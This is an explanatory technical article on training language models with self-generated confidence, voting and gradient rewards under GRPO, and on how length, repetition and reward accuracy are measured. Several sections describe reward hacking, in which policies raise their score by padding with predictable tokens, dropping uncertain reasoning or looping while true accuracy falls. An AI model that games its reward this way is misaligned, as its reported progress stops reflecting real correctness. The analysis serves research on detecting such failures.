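# Length inflation and repetition in language models trained on their own confidence or gradient signals

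## Training a language model on its own signals

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by sampling answers to many questions, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The score usually comes from outside the model, such as from a known solution to a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a program. Since 2025, several research groups have instead computed the score from the model's own probabilities, its own gradients, or the agreement among its own answers. Accuracy tends to rise at first, and He, Zuo and colleagues found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) that it sometimes rises as quickly as in training on known solutions. With further training, accuracy falls while the score keeps rising, as Lu, Yang and colleagues observed in three models in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026). The text also often drifts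 toward padded, repetitive reasoning or toward hardly any reasoning.

### Tokens, sampling and the policy

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This goes on until the draw produces a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit that the developer has set. The result, reasoning and final answer together, is a completion. Its probability given the prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

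$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_{<2})\cdots\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the completion, $y_{<t}$ is the completion tokens before it, $T$ is the length of the completion in tokens, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Because the model samples each token at random, two runs on the same prompt usually differ. How much they differ depends on how widely the model spreads its probability. After "17 × 6 =", one token may have nearly all the probability, while at the start of a new sentence dozens of tokens may be about equally likely. Entropy measures this spread and is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next.

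In reinforcement learning, the distribution $\pi_\theta$ is called a policy. In classical problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, a policy picks one small action after another. For a language model, the prompt is the situation, the whole completion usually counts as a single action, and one reward covers all of it (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Training can only reweight what the policy already samples, because nobody writes a better completion for the model to copy. A pattern that appears in a few completions can therefore spread if those completions happen to score well.

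### One step of GRPO

Much of the work on self-generated rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. Instead of that network, GRPO uses the average reward of several completions of the same prompt as the baseline for judging each one.

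A step begins with sampling. For each prompt the current policy generates a rollout group of $G$ completions. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used 7 in most of their experiments. A reward function then gives each completion a number $r_i$, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \bar{r})^2}}$$

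The numerator is the completion's reward minus the group mean $\bar{r}$, and the denominator is the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 6, the group has four completions, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If only the first completion answers 102, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Final answer | Correctness reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
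|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 112 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 112 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 92 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

(A program that divides by $G-1$ inside the square root, as is usual when estimating from a sample, gets +1.5 and −0.5 instead.) With three correct completions out of four, each correct one gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in absolute value. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

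The update then raises the probability of tokens in completions with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in completions with a negative one. Every token in a completion has the same advantage, because the reward contains no information about which tokens contributed to it. In the example, the multiplication gets the same credit as any idle remark before it. The objective also averages over the tokens within each completion, and this weighting affects length. To keep a single update from going too far, GRPO computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability at sampling time and stops giving credit once that ratio has moved beyond a narrow band around 1 in the favoured direction.

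The KL penalty restrains the policy over the whole run. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

GRPO subtracts $\beta$ times the divergence between the current policy and a frozen reference copy, normally the model at the start of training. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference, which limits how far it can change to increase reward. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. Many later projects dropped the penalty, and *GRPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used open implementation, now gives zero as the default.

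Lambert connects this change to longer training runs and to rewards that had become harder to over-optimize, meaning harder to raise without improving what they are meant to measure. That is a reasonable case for dropping the penalty when a checker supplies the reward, but a much weaker one when the reward comes from the policy. Practice still varies. Zhao and colleagues kept a small penalty of 0.005 for mathematics, while Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained with none.

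### Why researchers drop the correctness reward

The 1-or-0 reward in the example is a correctness reward, so someone has to provide something to check answers against. Zhao and colleagues point out that mathematics requires solutions annotated by experts, and programming requires thorough test suites and an environment to run them in. Jin and colleagues add that tests are often missing or unreliable for work on whole code repositories. Much writing and advice has no checker at all. As models match or pass human experts in specialised fields, He and colleagues argue, trustworthy labels will become hard to get at any price.

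These arguments are strongest for open-ended tasks. Yet most of the experiments have used mathematics and code, where checkers exist, partly because researchers need known answers to tell whether the training worked.

An intrinsic reward replaces the checker with a quantity computed only from the model's own outputs, probabilities or gradients. The rest of the GRPO step can stay the same. Researchers have tried three main kinds of intrinsic reward.

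A confidence reward is higher when the model's next-token distributions are more peaked, or when the tokens it chose were more probable. INTUITOR, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses self-certainty, the average divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's next-token distribution. Its premise is that models tend to be less certain on problems they cannot solve, so certainty might stand in for correctness. Unlike correctness rewards, confidence scores are real numbers that almost never tie, so nearly every group yields an update, even one in which all the answers are wrong.

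Majority voting rewards agreement instead. A completion earns 1 if its final answer matches the most common answer in the group, and 0 otherwise. In the 17 × 6 example, the most common answer is 112, so the two completions that end in 112 get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. The update therefore makes the only correct completion less likely. Voting helps when the most common answer is right, as it is for many problems. It also needs final answers that a program can extract and compare. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, see this as a limit on its use for open-ended text. Jin and colleagues raise a similar problem for code, where two programs can do the same job with almost no lines in common.

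The third kind of signal is gradient size. A completion's loss is the average negative log-probability of its tokens. The gradient of that loss gives the direction and size of the parameter change that would make the completion more likely, and the gradient norm is the size. VIGOR, the method of Wen and colleagues, rewards completions with small length-corrected gradient norms, on the idea that a small norm means the text already fits the policy well.

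None of these signals contains any information about the true answer, and they change as training changes the policy. He and colleagues observe that a compiler does not become a worse checker when the model changes. A confidence score depends on the model, so an update that makes the model more certain of everything raises the score whether or not any answer has improved.

### How completions degenerate

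Length inflation is growth in completion length without a gain in correctness. The extra tokens may restate the problem, recheck a settled result, or continue after the answer. The extreme case is maximum-length collapse, in which completions run to the token limit. Researchers choose this limit, and it varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* uses 1,024 tokens, while the code experiments of Jin and colleagues use 8,192. A completion that reaches the limit may break off before stating an answer, and it is then marked wrong even if its reasoning is sound.

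Short-response collapse is the opposite of length inflation: completions shrink until only a few high-confidence lines remain, without the working. Jin and colleagues saw this with all four confidence rewards they tried on code. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, got severe length inflation when they removed the length correction from their gradient reward. So the lack of a correctness check does not by itself determine whether responses get longer or shorter.

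The repetition rate is the share of a completion's n-grams (runs of $n$ tokens) that repeat earlier ones. A rate above zero is normal, because a derivation copies expressions from one line to the next. In a degenerate run, the model produces the same phrase or step over and over. Such repetition often accompanies length inflation, but completions in the code experiments became more repetitive even as they got shorter.

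### Telling inflation from useful reasoning

Longer completions are not necessarily a fault. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, produced steadily longer reasoning as training went on, and its developers linked the growth to success on harder problems. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) quotes their account but reports that median completion length fell when two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters were trained with clean correctness rewards.

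Longer outputs are useful reasoning rather than inflation if correctness rises with length. Lambert applies the same standard when he calls extra tokens that don't improve performance wasted energy. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained families of policies on correctness rewards and varied how strongly the training discouraged length. In many settings, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or declined. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the best length-penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base solved 24.7% of problems with completions of around 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty solved 19.5% and averaged over 12,000 tokens.

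Nohara and colleagues also found that the most common answer across many samples kept improving with length, even where the accuracy of individual samples had stalled or dropped. The individual answers varied more, but the most common one was correct more often. Whether the extra tokens were wasted therefore depends partly on how the model is used, since someone who takes a vote over many samples may get a better answer even where a single sample has become less accurate.

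Comparing the accuracy of a model's long and short completions is misleading because long completions tend to be harder attempts, which fail more often anyway. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy in Qwen3-4B. The correlation fell to about zero among completions that followed the same reasoning plan and differed only in wordiness.

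A better comparison follows the same questions through training. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) did this with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. With a reward for longer reasoning, length increased as intended, but the later growth tended to come with more cyclic steps, so the added tokens may have been redundant. With a reward for shorter reasoning, Qwen3-4B's completions at first became shorter without losing correctness. Their average length then began to climb again, mainly because incorrect completions were getting longer.

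## How length and repetition are measured during training

Most studies of self-generated rewards plot the mean completion length, the average number of tokens per completion in a training step. Recording it takes almost no computation, but the token limit caps each length in the average. If a completion would have run to $T$ tokens and the limit is $L$, the program records $\min(T, L)$.

### Truncated and finished completions

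A low limit on completion length can hide most of the growth. If the limit is 8,192 tokens and completions that used to end after 7,300 would now run to 30,000, the recorded mean rises by only 12%. Jin and colleagues used this limit, and in some of their runs the mean rose only from about 7,300 to 8,100 tokens during a maximum-length collapse. Wen and colleagues limited completions to 1,024 tokens in their mathematics runs, so the recorded mean could not exceed that.

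The truncation rate helps here. *Demystifying OPD* (2026), a study of models that learn from a teacher model's feedback on their own text, defines it as

$$\mathrm{TruncRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{trunc}(y_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of completions. $\mathrm{trunc}(y_i)$ is 1 if completion $y_i$ stopped because it ran out of tokens, and 0 if it stopped because the model produced the end-of-text token. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, call the same quantity the clip ratio. (In the settings that Wen and colleagues list, "clip ratio" means something else, the width of the band within which GRPO lets token probabilities move.) When Xin and colleagues tried a reward that rose in a straight line with length, on top of a correctness reward, 52.9% of completions hit the 3,072-token limit by step 54.

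The mean can also hide a split between very short and very long completions. Ten completions of 4,100 tokens have the same mean as five of 200 and five of 8,000. With a limit of 8,000, the truncation rate is zero in one case and 50% in the other. The mean length of the completions that end by themselves is 4,100 in one case and 200 in the other. The three numbers fit together:

$$\text{mean length} = s L + (1-s)\, m$$

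Here $s$ is the truncation rate and $m$ is the mean length of the completions that were not truncated. Any two of $s$, $m$ and the overall mean length determine the third, so readers cannot work out $s$ or $m$ from a paper that reports only the overall mean.

The mean length of completions that end before the limit, $m$, can also mislead on its own. If three completions of 1,000, 2,000 and 7,000 tokens each grow by a fifth under a limit of 8,000, the longest hits the limit and drops out of $m$. The mean then falls from 3,333 to 1,800 even though every completion got longer.

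Some studies also track the longest completion. *AutoGraph-R1* (2025), which trained models to build knowledge graphs from text, reports that the mean length of its Llama models' completions fluctuated while the maximum often reached the context limit, a sign of severe repetition loops. A single looping completion can raise the maximum, so it gives early warning of looping but doesn't show how common it is.

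### The n-gram repetition rate

Length alone does not show whether the extra tokens are new. The usual test counts n-grams:

$$\mathrm{rep}_n(y) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams in } y}{T - n + 1}$$

The repetition rate is 1 minus the ratio of distinct n-grams to total n-grams in a completion. Suppose a completion consists of "the sum is 4" written three times, and each word is one token. It has 12 tokens and therefore 10 trigrams (n-grams with $n = 3$). Only four are distinct: "the sum is", "sum is 4", "is 4 the" and "4 the sum". The rate is $1 - 4/10 = 0.6$. If the model writes the phrase ten times, there are 38 trigrams but still only four distinct ones, so the rate rises to 0.89.

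The repetition rate depends on $n$. For the three-phrase text, it is 0.67 with single words and 0.5 with runs of five. The rate also depends on the definition of repetition. Wen and colleagues describe their measure as the fraction of repeated trigrams within a completion but give no formula. This could mean the share of trigrams that repeat an earlier one, which is 0.6 for the same text. It could also mean the share that occur more than once anywhere in the text, which is 1.0 because all ten do.

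Jin and colleagues report a "repetition ratio" without defining it. The ratio starts at 0.001 in their runs, when completions are about 7,300 tokens long. A trigram rate that low would mean only about seven repeated trigrams per completion, which is implausibly few for long reasoning about code. The ratio probably counts something rarer, such as longer repeated n-grams or loops. Its rise within a run is still informative, but its level can't safely be compared with trigram rates from other papers.

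### Substrings, loops and compression

Xin and colleagues measured repetition as a ratio based on the longest repeated substring, which is the longest stretch of text that occurs at least twice. They give no formula, but the natural denominator is the length of the whole text. The ratio in the three-phrase example would then be 0.67 if the two copies may overlap (eight words) and 0.33 if they may not (four words).

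Their study asked whether a reward for correct formatting and moderate length, with no check on the answer, would teach a model to pad. On 500 test problems, the ratio was high at the start of training under both this reward and a correctness reward, mainly because of bad formatting in which the models repeated the LaTeX command that puts a box around a final answer. The models stopped doing this within 15 steps, and the ratio then dropped and stayed stable. Without the starting value, a reader might have blamed the reward for repetition that predated training.

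Individual completions can still loop when the average is stable, and Xin and colleagues print an example. On a problem about two dog walkers' pay, where the correct answer is 5, the model sets up the wrong equation and gets zero, which the problem excludes. It then writes twice that it will solve the problem step by step again, each time repeating the same equation.

A ratio based on the single longest repeated substring suits this kind of verbatim copying better than other kinds of repetition. A text that repeats twenty different short phrases has no long repeated stretch, and a loop with a counter ("Check 1 passes. Check 2 passes.") breaks the match at every number.

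In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) penalized repetition using three detectors while training models to reason in languages other than English. The first looks for back-to-back loops of one to five tokens, starting with the longest to avoid counting a loop twice. The second flags any token that makes up more than 15% of the text, and the third flags runs of four or more identical characters. They divide the total by the square root of the completion's length and cap the result at 1. The loop detector would catch "the sum is 4" repeated back to back. The frequency detector would flag all four words, but in a 12-word text it would flag any word that occurs twice, so the 15% threshold makes sense only for longer texts.

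The same paper uses looser thresholds to clean its training corpus. It counts a loop only after 15 identical n-grams in a row, or 30 identical single tokens. A text also fails if it has at least 200 tokens and the compression program zlib shrinks it to an eighteenth of its size or less. Repetitive text compresses well because zlib replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to an earlier copy. *Demystifying OPD* also uses zlib, classifying each completion as highly repetitive or not and reporting the share that are. *MiroMind-M1* (2025), a project on mathematical reasoning, uses a score between 0 and 1 that depends on how early the repetition begins.

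These papers give similar names to quite different quantities. The table shows what a value of 0.3 would mean in each.

| Study | Meaning of a repetition value of 0.3 |
|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | On average, 30% of a completion's trigrams are repeats |
| Xin and colleagues | The longest passage that occurs twice makes up 30% of the text |
| *Demystifying OPD* | 30% of completions are highly repetitive |
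| *MiroMind-M1* | Repetition set in fairly late in the completion |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | A mixed penalty for loops, frequent tokens and repeated characters, scaled by length |
| Jin and colleagues | Unclear, since the paper gives no definition |

Measurements of repetition also depend on which completions are checked. Xin and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 in training but tested with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the completions they checked for repetition were not the ones rewarded during training.

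### What distorts a repetition score

Longer texts repeat more n-grams by chance. As a rough model, suppose a writer draws trigrams at random from $M$ equally likely ones. After $K$ draws the expected repetition rate is about

$$1 - \frac{M}{K}\left(1 - e^{-K/M}\right)$$

If trigrams were drawn at random from $M = 10{,}000$ equally likely ones, the repetition rate would be about 1% after 250 trigrams, 5% after 1,000 and 31% after 8,000, even without any loops. Real text uses some trigrams far more than others, so repeats come sooner. When a run's completions get longer, part of any rise in the trigram repetition rate therefore comes from the added length alone. Computing the rate in windows of equal length removes most of this effect, but the windows need to include the end of the text to avoid missing loops, which tend to be there once they have started.

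Longer completions repeat more trigrams by chance. Wen and colleagues found similar trigram repetition rates in INTUITOR's long completions and VIGOR's much shorter ones, and concluded that length growth and repetition are separate matters. But if anything, the similar rates suggest that the shorter completions were more repetitive for their size. In the code experiments of Jin and colleagues, repetition rose while completions shrank. Chance cannot explain that rise, so it is better evidence of real degeneration.

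Mathematical writing also repeats itself for good reason. Xin and colleagues print a correct solution to a puzzle about bags of coins, in which the model tries 5, 13, 21 and 29 coins per bag. Each time, it uses almost the same sentences to give the next smallest value, work out the total and say that the total is still too small. A trigram count would score this solution as repetitive, much like the dog-walking loop, although here the numbers change and the search makes progress. Notation can also raise the count, because a tokenizer may split a LaTeX command into several tokens, which then recur together every time the command appears.

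A low repetition score is weak evidence that added length is useful, because a model can pad its output without repeating itself word for word. For example, it can check 17 × 6 = 102 by addition, then through 10 × 6 + 7 × 6, then by division, using new words each time. None of these checks changes the answer, and hardly any trigrams recur. Substring and compression measures do little better, since they also depend on literal copies.

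### Entropy and reasoning words

Researchers often plot entropy alongside length and repetition. Entropy drops when a model is stuck in a repetition loop, because the next token is nearly certain. It also drops during successful training, as the model settles on good answers. He et al. found that entropy fell faster under a majority-voting reward than under a correctness reward, even in the early phase when both improved accuracy. Entropy also doesn't show whether completions are getting longer or shorter. Jin et al. saw very low entropy both in runs where completions reached the token limit and in runs where they shrank to around 1,000 tokens. When the reward is negative entropy, the entropy curve is the reward curve with its sign reversed.

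Counting words associated with reasoning gives some idea of what the text contains. Xin and colleagues counted words for verification ("wait", "check"), looking back ("recall"), trying another route ("alternatively"), contrast ("however") and working in steps. Under their format-and-length reward, these words became more frequent, mostly on hard problems, where accuracy also improved. They warn that more of these words do not necessarily mean better performance, since some completions keep switching approach and never finish. In the dog-walking loop, for example, every pointless restart raises the count because "step by step" is on their list.

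Whether reasoning words are measured as a count or a density also affects the conclusion. Jin and colleagues use both terms for what appears to be the same curve, which fell from about 12 to below 5 as completions shrank from over 7,000 tokens to under 1,000. If the curve shows density, reasoning words became scarcer, but if it shows a count per completion, they became roughly three times as dense and the count fell only because the completions were shorter.

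### Checking the reward against correct answers

None of the measures so far can show whether the reward still favours correct answers. For that, researchers look at the completions that the reward ranks highest. Wen and colleagues track the accuracy of the top quarter of each rollout group, which is two completions out of eight. For confidence rewards, He and colleagues use only the top one:

$$\text{Label Accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the highest-reward completion for prompt } i \text{ is correct}\right]$$

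Here $M$ is the number of prompts, and the bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. For majority voting, the same name refers to the share of prompts whose most common answer is correct.

Top-ranked accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of the whole group. If both are 50%, the reward is selecting correct completions no better than chance. If both fall together, the policy has got worse, but the ranking may be as good as before. Wen and colleagues report accuracy for the best-ranked and worst-ranked completions in one VIGOR run with a 3-billion-parameter model. At step 10, the best-ranked completions were right 70.5% of the time and the worst-ranked 52.7%. At step 20, the figures were 72.3% and 63.4%, so the best-ranked completions were still more accurate, but by a smaller margin. The run lasted 156 steps, so both checks were too early to show any late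 drift.

Jin and colleagues use a rank-biserial correlation instead. They pair each correct solution with each incorrect one, then take the share of pairs in which the correct solution has the higher confidence and subtract the share in which the incorrect one does. If the correct solutions score 5 and 3 and the incorrect ones 4 and 2, the correct solution scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the correlation is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Zero means that confidence carries no information about correctness. Pooling solutions from different problems can inflate the correlation, because a model may be both more confident and more often right on easy problems. GRPO only compares completions of the same prompt, so a high pooled correlation does not guarantee a useful training signal.

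The most direct check compares the reward with true accuracy. For majority voting, He and colleagues plot the average voting reward against the average correctness reward for the same completions. In the earlier example of 17 × 6, with answers 102, 112, 112 and 92, the voting reward averages 0.5 and the correctness reward 0.25. If training changes all four answers to 112, the averages become 1 and 0. Confidence rewards and accuracy are on different scales, so the difference between a self-certainty of 24 and an accuracy percentage has no meaning. For these rewards, the warning sign is that the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls.

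He et al. also report "reward accuracy", the share of completions for which the voting reward equals the correctness reward. In the 17 × 6 group it is 0.25, because only the answer 92 gets the same reward, zero, from both. (Their example of such lucky agreement is a correct minority answer that receives zero, but by their own formula that is a disagreement.) Reward accuracy can be high even when every answer is wrong. If eight completions give eight different wrong answers, the vote picks one and the other seven correctly receive zero, so reward accuracy is 0.875.

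Measuring top-ranked accuracy, or the gap between reward and accuracy, requires known answers, because the policy's probabilities determine which completion ranks first but not whether it is correct. Wen and colleagues used reference answers only for monitoring and kept them out of VIGOR's reward. In a field without known answers, a developer would have to label some problems to measure either quantity, and a small labeled set gives imprecise estimates. With 200 problems and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a real drop of five points could easily go unnoticed. If the developer also uses those labels to decide when to stop training, they influence the final model even though they were never part of the reward.

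## How confidence rewards depend on length

A confidence reward combines the scores of all token positions into one number for the whole completion. Each score might be the entropy of the next-token distribution, and the rule for combining them might be to average, add or multiply. Papers on these rewards mostly discuss the score, but the rule matters at least as much in determining whether long or short completions get higher rewards.

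### Scoring one position

Let $p_t(v)$ be the probability that the policy gives to token $v$ at position $t$, and let $|V|$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For self-certainty, the divergence between the uniform distribution $U$ and $p_t$ at one position is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t) = \sum_{v} \frac{1}{|V|}\log\frac{1/|V|}{p_t(v)} = -\log|V| - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v}\log p_t(v)$$

This is zero when $p_t$ is uniform and grows as the model pushes some tokens' probabilities toward zero. Jin and colleagues print both terms with the opposite sign, which would give the flattest distributions the highest scores. The self-certainty values they report are positive and rise during training, so the sign error is probably in the paper and not in the code. In an appendix, He and colleagues add $\log|V|$ where they should subtract it. With an averaged reward, this error shifts every completion's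 reward by the same amount, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group mean. With a summed reward, the error would be added once per token and would favor longer completions.

The other common scores are simpler. Token entropy is

$$H(p_t) = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

and enters the reward with a minus sign, so that lower entropy earns more. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A third score is $\log p_t(y_t)$, the log-probability of the token that the model actually drew. Probability disparity is the gap between the two largest probabilities in $p_t$.

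These scores can disagree about which distribution is more confident. Take a vocabulary of four tokens:

| Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Disparity | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 1.27 |
| 0.5, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 0.002 | 2.42 |

The model is more confident in the top row according to entropy and disparity, because one token is clearly the most likely. It is more confident in the bottom row according to self-certainty, because the tokens other than the top two have almost no probability. These unlikely tokens affect self-certainty even more with a real vocabulary. Jin and colleagues report an average self-certainty of about 24 early in training. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that means an average log-probability of about −36 across the vocabulary, so the score mostly reflects tokens that the model would almost never sample.

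*PRISM* (2026), a paper on training without checkable rewards, calls self-certainty mode-seeking and entropy mode-covering. Those terms usually describe the effects of minimising a divergence. Both rewards instead favour a larger divergence from the uniform distribution, so the labels help little here.

Jin and colleagues point out that entropy, self-certainty and disparity at a position depend only on the text before it, not on the token the model draws there. GRPO also treats the reward as a constant when computing gradients. A completion therefore scores well under these measures when its earlier tokens lead into passages where the next token is easy to predict, such as a restatement of the question or a copied equation. When Zhao and colleagues instead used self-certainty directly as a loss, so that training could raise it at every position, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

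### Averages, sums and products

Five formulas cover most of the confidence rewards in use:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Self-certainty:}\quad & r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t)\\
\text{Token entropy:}\quad & r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)\\
\text{Average log-probability:}\quad & r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t(y_t)\\
\text{Whole-sequence probability:}\quad & r = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y_t)\\
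\text{Probability disparity:}\quad & r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\max_v p_t(v) - \operatorname*{second\,max}_v\, p_t(v)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

INTUITOR uses self-certainty. RENT (Reinforcement Learning via Entropy Minimization) uses token entropy. Papers usually cite EM-RL for average log-probability, which many call trajectory-level entropy, although the original EM-RL adds the log-probabilities without dividing by length. RLSC (Reinforcement Learning via Self-Confidence) uses the whole-sequence probability. Probability disparity comes from RLSF, a method by van Niekerk and colleagues. The RLSF formula given by He and colleagues measures the gap only over the final answer's tokens, while Jin and colleagues average it over the whole completion, as above. With the answer-only version, extra reasoning can raise the reward only by making the answer easier to predict.

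Suppose a completion has 200 tokens with an average entropy of 0.6 nats, and the model then adds 200 easy tokens at 0.05 nats each, perhaps by repeating its derivation. The total entropy rises from 120 to 130 nats, but the average falls to 0.325. The padded version therefore scores higher if the model is rewarded for low average entropy, and the original scores higher if it is rewarded for low total entropy. If the reward is instead the probability of the whole sequence, and the original 200 tokens have a mean log-probability of −0.5, cutting the completion to 100 tokens of the same kind raises the logarithm of the reward from −100 to −50.

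| Reward | Change to the completion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative average entropy | Add 200 easy tokens | −0.6 | −0.325 |
| Negative summed entropy | Add 200 easy tokens | −120 | −130 |
| Log of whole-sequence probability | Cut 200 tokens to 100 | −100 | −50 |

More generally, adding $k$ tokens with average entropy $h$ to $T$ tokens with average entropy $h_0$ gives a new average of

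$$\frac{T h_0 + k h}{T + k}$$

which is lower than $h_0$ whenever $h$ is. The extra tokens don't have to be useful or even new. They only have to be easier to predict than the text so far.

A model can also raise an averaged confidence reward by leaving out uncertain tokens. Suppose that the original 200 tokens consist of 160 at 0.1 nats and 40 at 2.6 nats, which also average 0.6. Without the 40 uncertain tokens, the completion is a fifth shorter and its average entropy is 0.1, well below what padding achieved. So an averaged reward does not by itself favour either long or short completions. The uncertain tokens may also matter most. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted transitional words such as "but", "wait" and "since", where models tend to have high entropy, and found that they became rarer as training on confidence rewards went on.

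A reward based on summed entropy or log-probability favours brevity because each token lowers the reward. But a thousand tokens of a loop at 0.001 nats each lower it by only one nat, so it penalises looping only slightly. Summing self-certainty or disparity would favour length, since those scores are never negative and each extra token would raise the total.

Whole-sequence probability ranks completions in the same order as the summed log-probability, but the gaps between rewards are very different. In the example, halving the completion's length multiplies the reward by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. In a GRPO group of eight, one completion would usually account for nearly all the total reward. It would get an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven about −0.38 each, even if some of those seven were far more probable than others.

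### EM-RL, RENT and RLSC

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, introduced two versions of EM-RL, one that sums the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens and one that sums the negative entropies at each step. They recommend the log-probability version for shorter mathematics problems and the entropy version for problems that need long reasoning, where low uncertainty at each step might keep the model on track. But the summed entropy also penalizes every step, so it does not obviously suit long reasoning.

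For mathematics, Agarwal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 35,000 problems without answers, with four completions per problem. They subtracted the average reward of the other three completions from each completion's reward, instead of using GRPO's advantage. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 24.9% to 42.9% with summed entropy and 41.6% with summed log-probability, compared with 42.1% for GRPO with correct answers. The method did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its accuracy on the 500-problem MATH test rose from 40.6% to 41.0% with the entropy version, compared with 52.0% after training with correct answers. They also stopped each run early based on validation performance, so their results show little about what these rewards do if training continues.

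Many later comparisons used the name EM-RL for a different reward, one averaged over tokens rather than summed. Zhang and colleagues say they added the factor $1/T$ to EM-RL's log-probability reward, but they don't say this about their entropy reward, which has the same factor. He and colleagues list the averaged formula under EM-RL, though their text describes it as the log-probability of the sequence. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, keeps the original sum for the entropy version. Padding lowers the summed reward but can raise the averaged one, so evidence of padding under the averaged reward should not count against EM-RL as its developers defined it.

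RENT's confidence reward was an average over tokens from the start. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen, Mistral and Llama models with GRPO. They trained on the test questions, without the answers, for every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 27.0% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Rewarding only correct formatting raised it to 15.6%, so better formatting accounts for only part of the gain.

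In the RENT experiments, confidence in the last few tokens correlated most strongly with a correct answer, while confidence in early tokens correlated weakly. But the RENT reward averages over the whole completion, so the most informative tokens have less weight in longer text. In a completion of 2,000 tokens, the last 50 make up 2.5% of the average. A model can change the other 97.5% a great deal without making its answer more reliable.

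RLSC came out of an attempt to simplify majority voting. Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, reasoned that voting picks the most probable answer, and they replaced it with the probability that two independent samples are identical:

$$F = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^2$$

The probability that two sampled completions match exactly, $F$, equals the expected probability of a single sampled completion, so the reward is the whole-sequence probability. Two solutions can reach the same answer with hardly a sentence in common. An exact match between long completions is so unlikely that $F$ mostly reflects the shortest and most predictable ones, whereas a vote on final answers does not depend on length.

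Li and colleagues trained for only 10 or 20 steps on AIME 2024, with 16 completions per question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500, the same 500-problem test. They report that answers became shorter on all benchmarks but did not measure by how much. Their worked example is not convincing evidence. The printed problem is to find the smallest value of $a$ for which a graph meets a certain line twice, but the tuned model's solution, which they mark correct, finds the largest value for which the graph meets every horizontal line.

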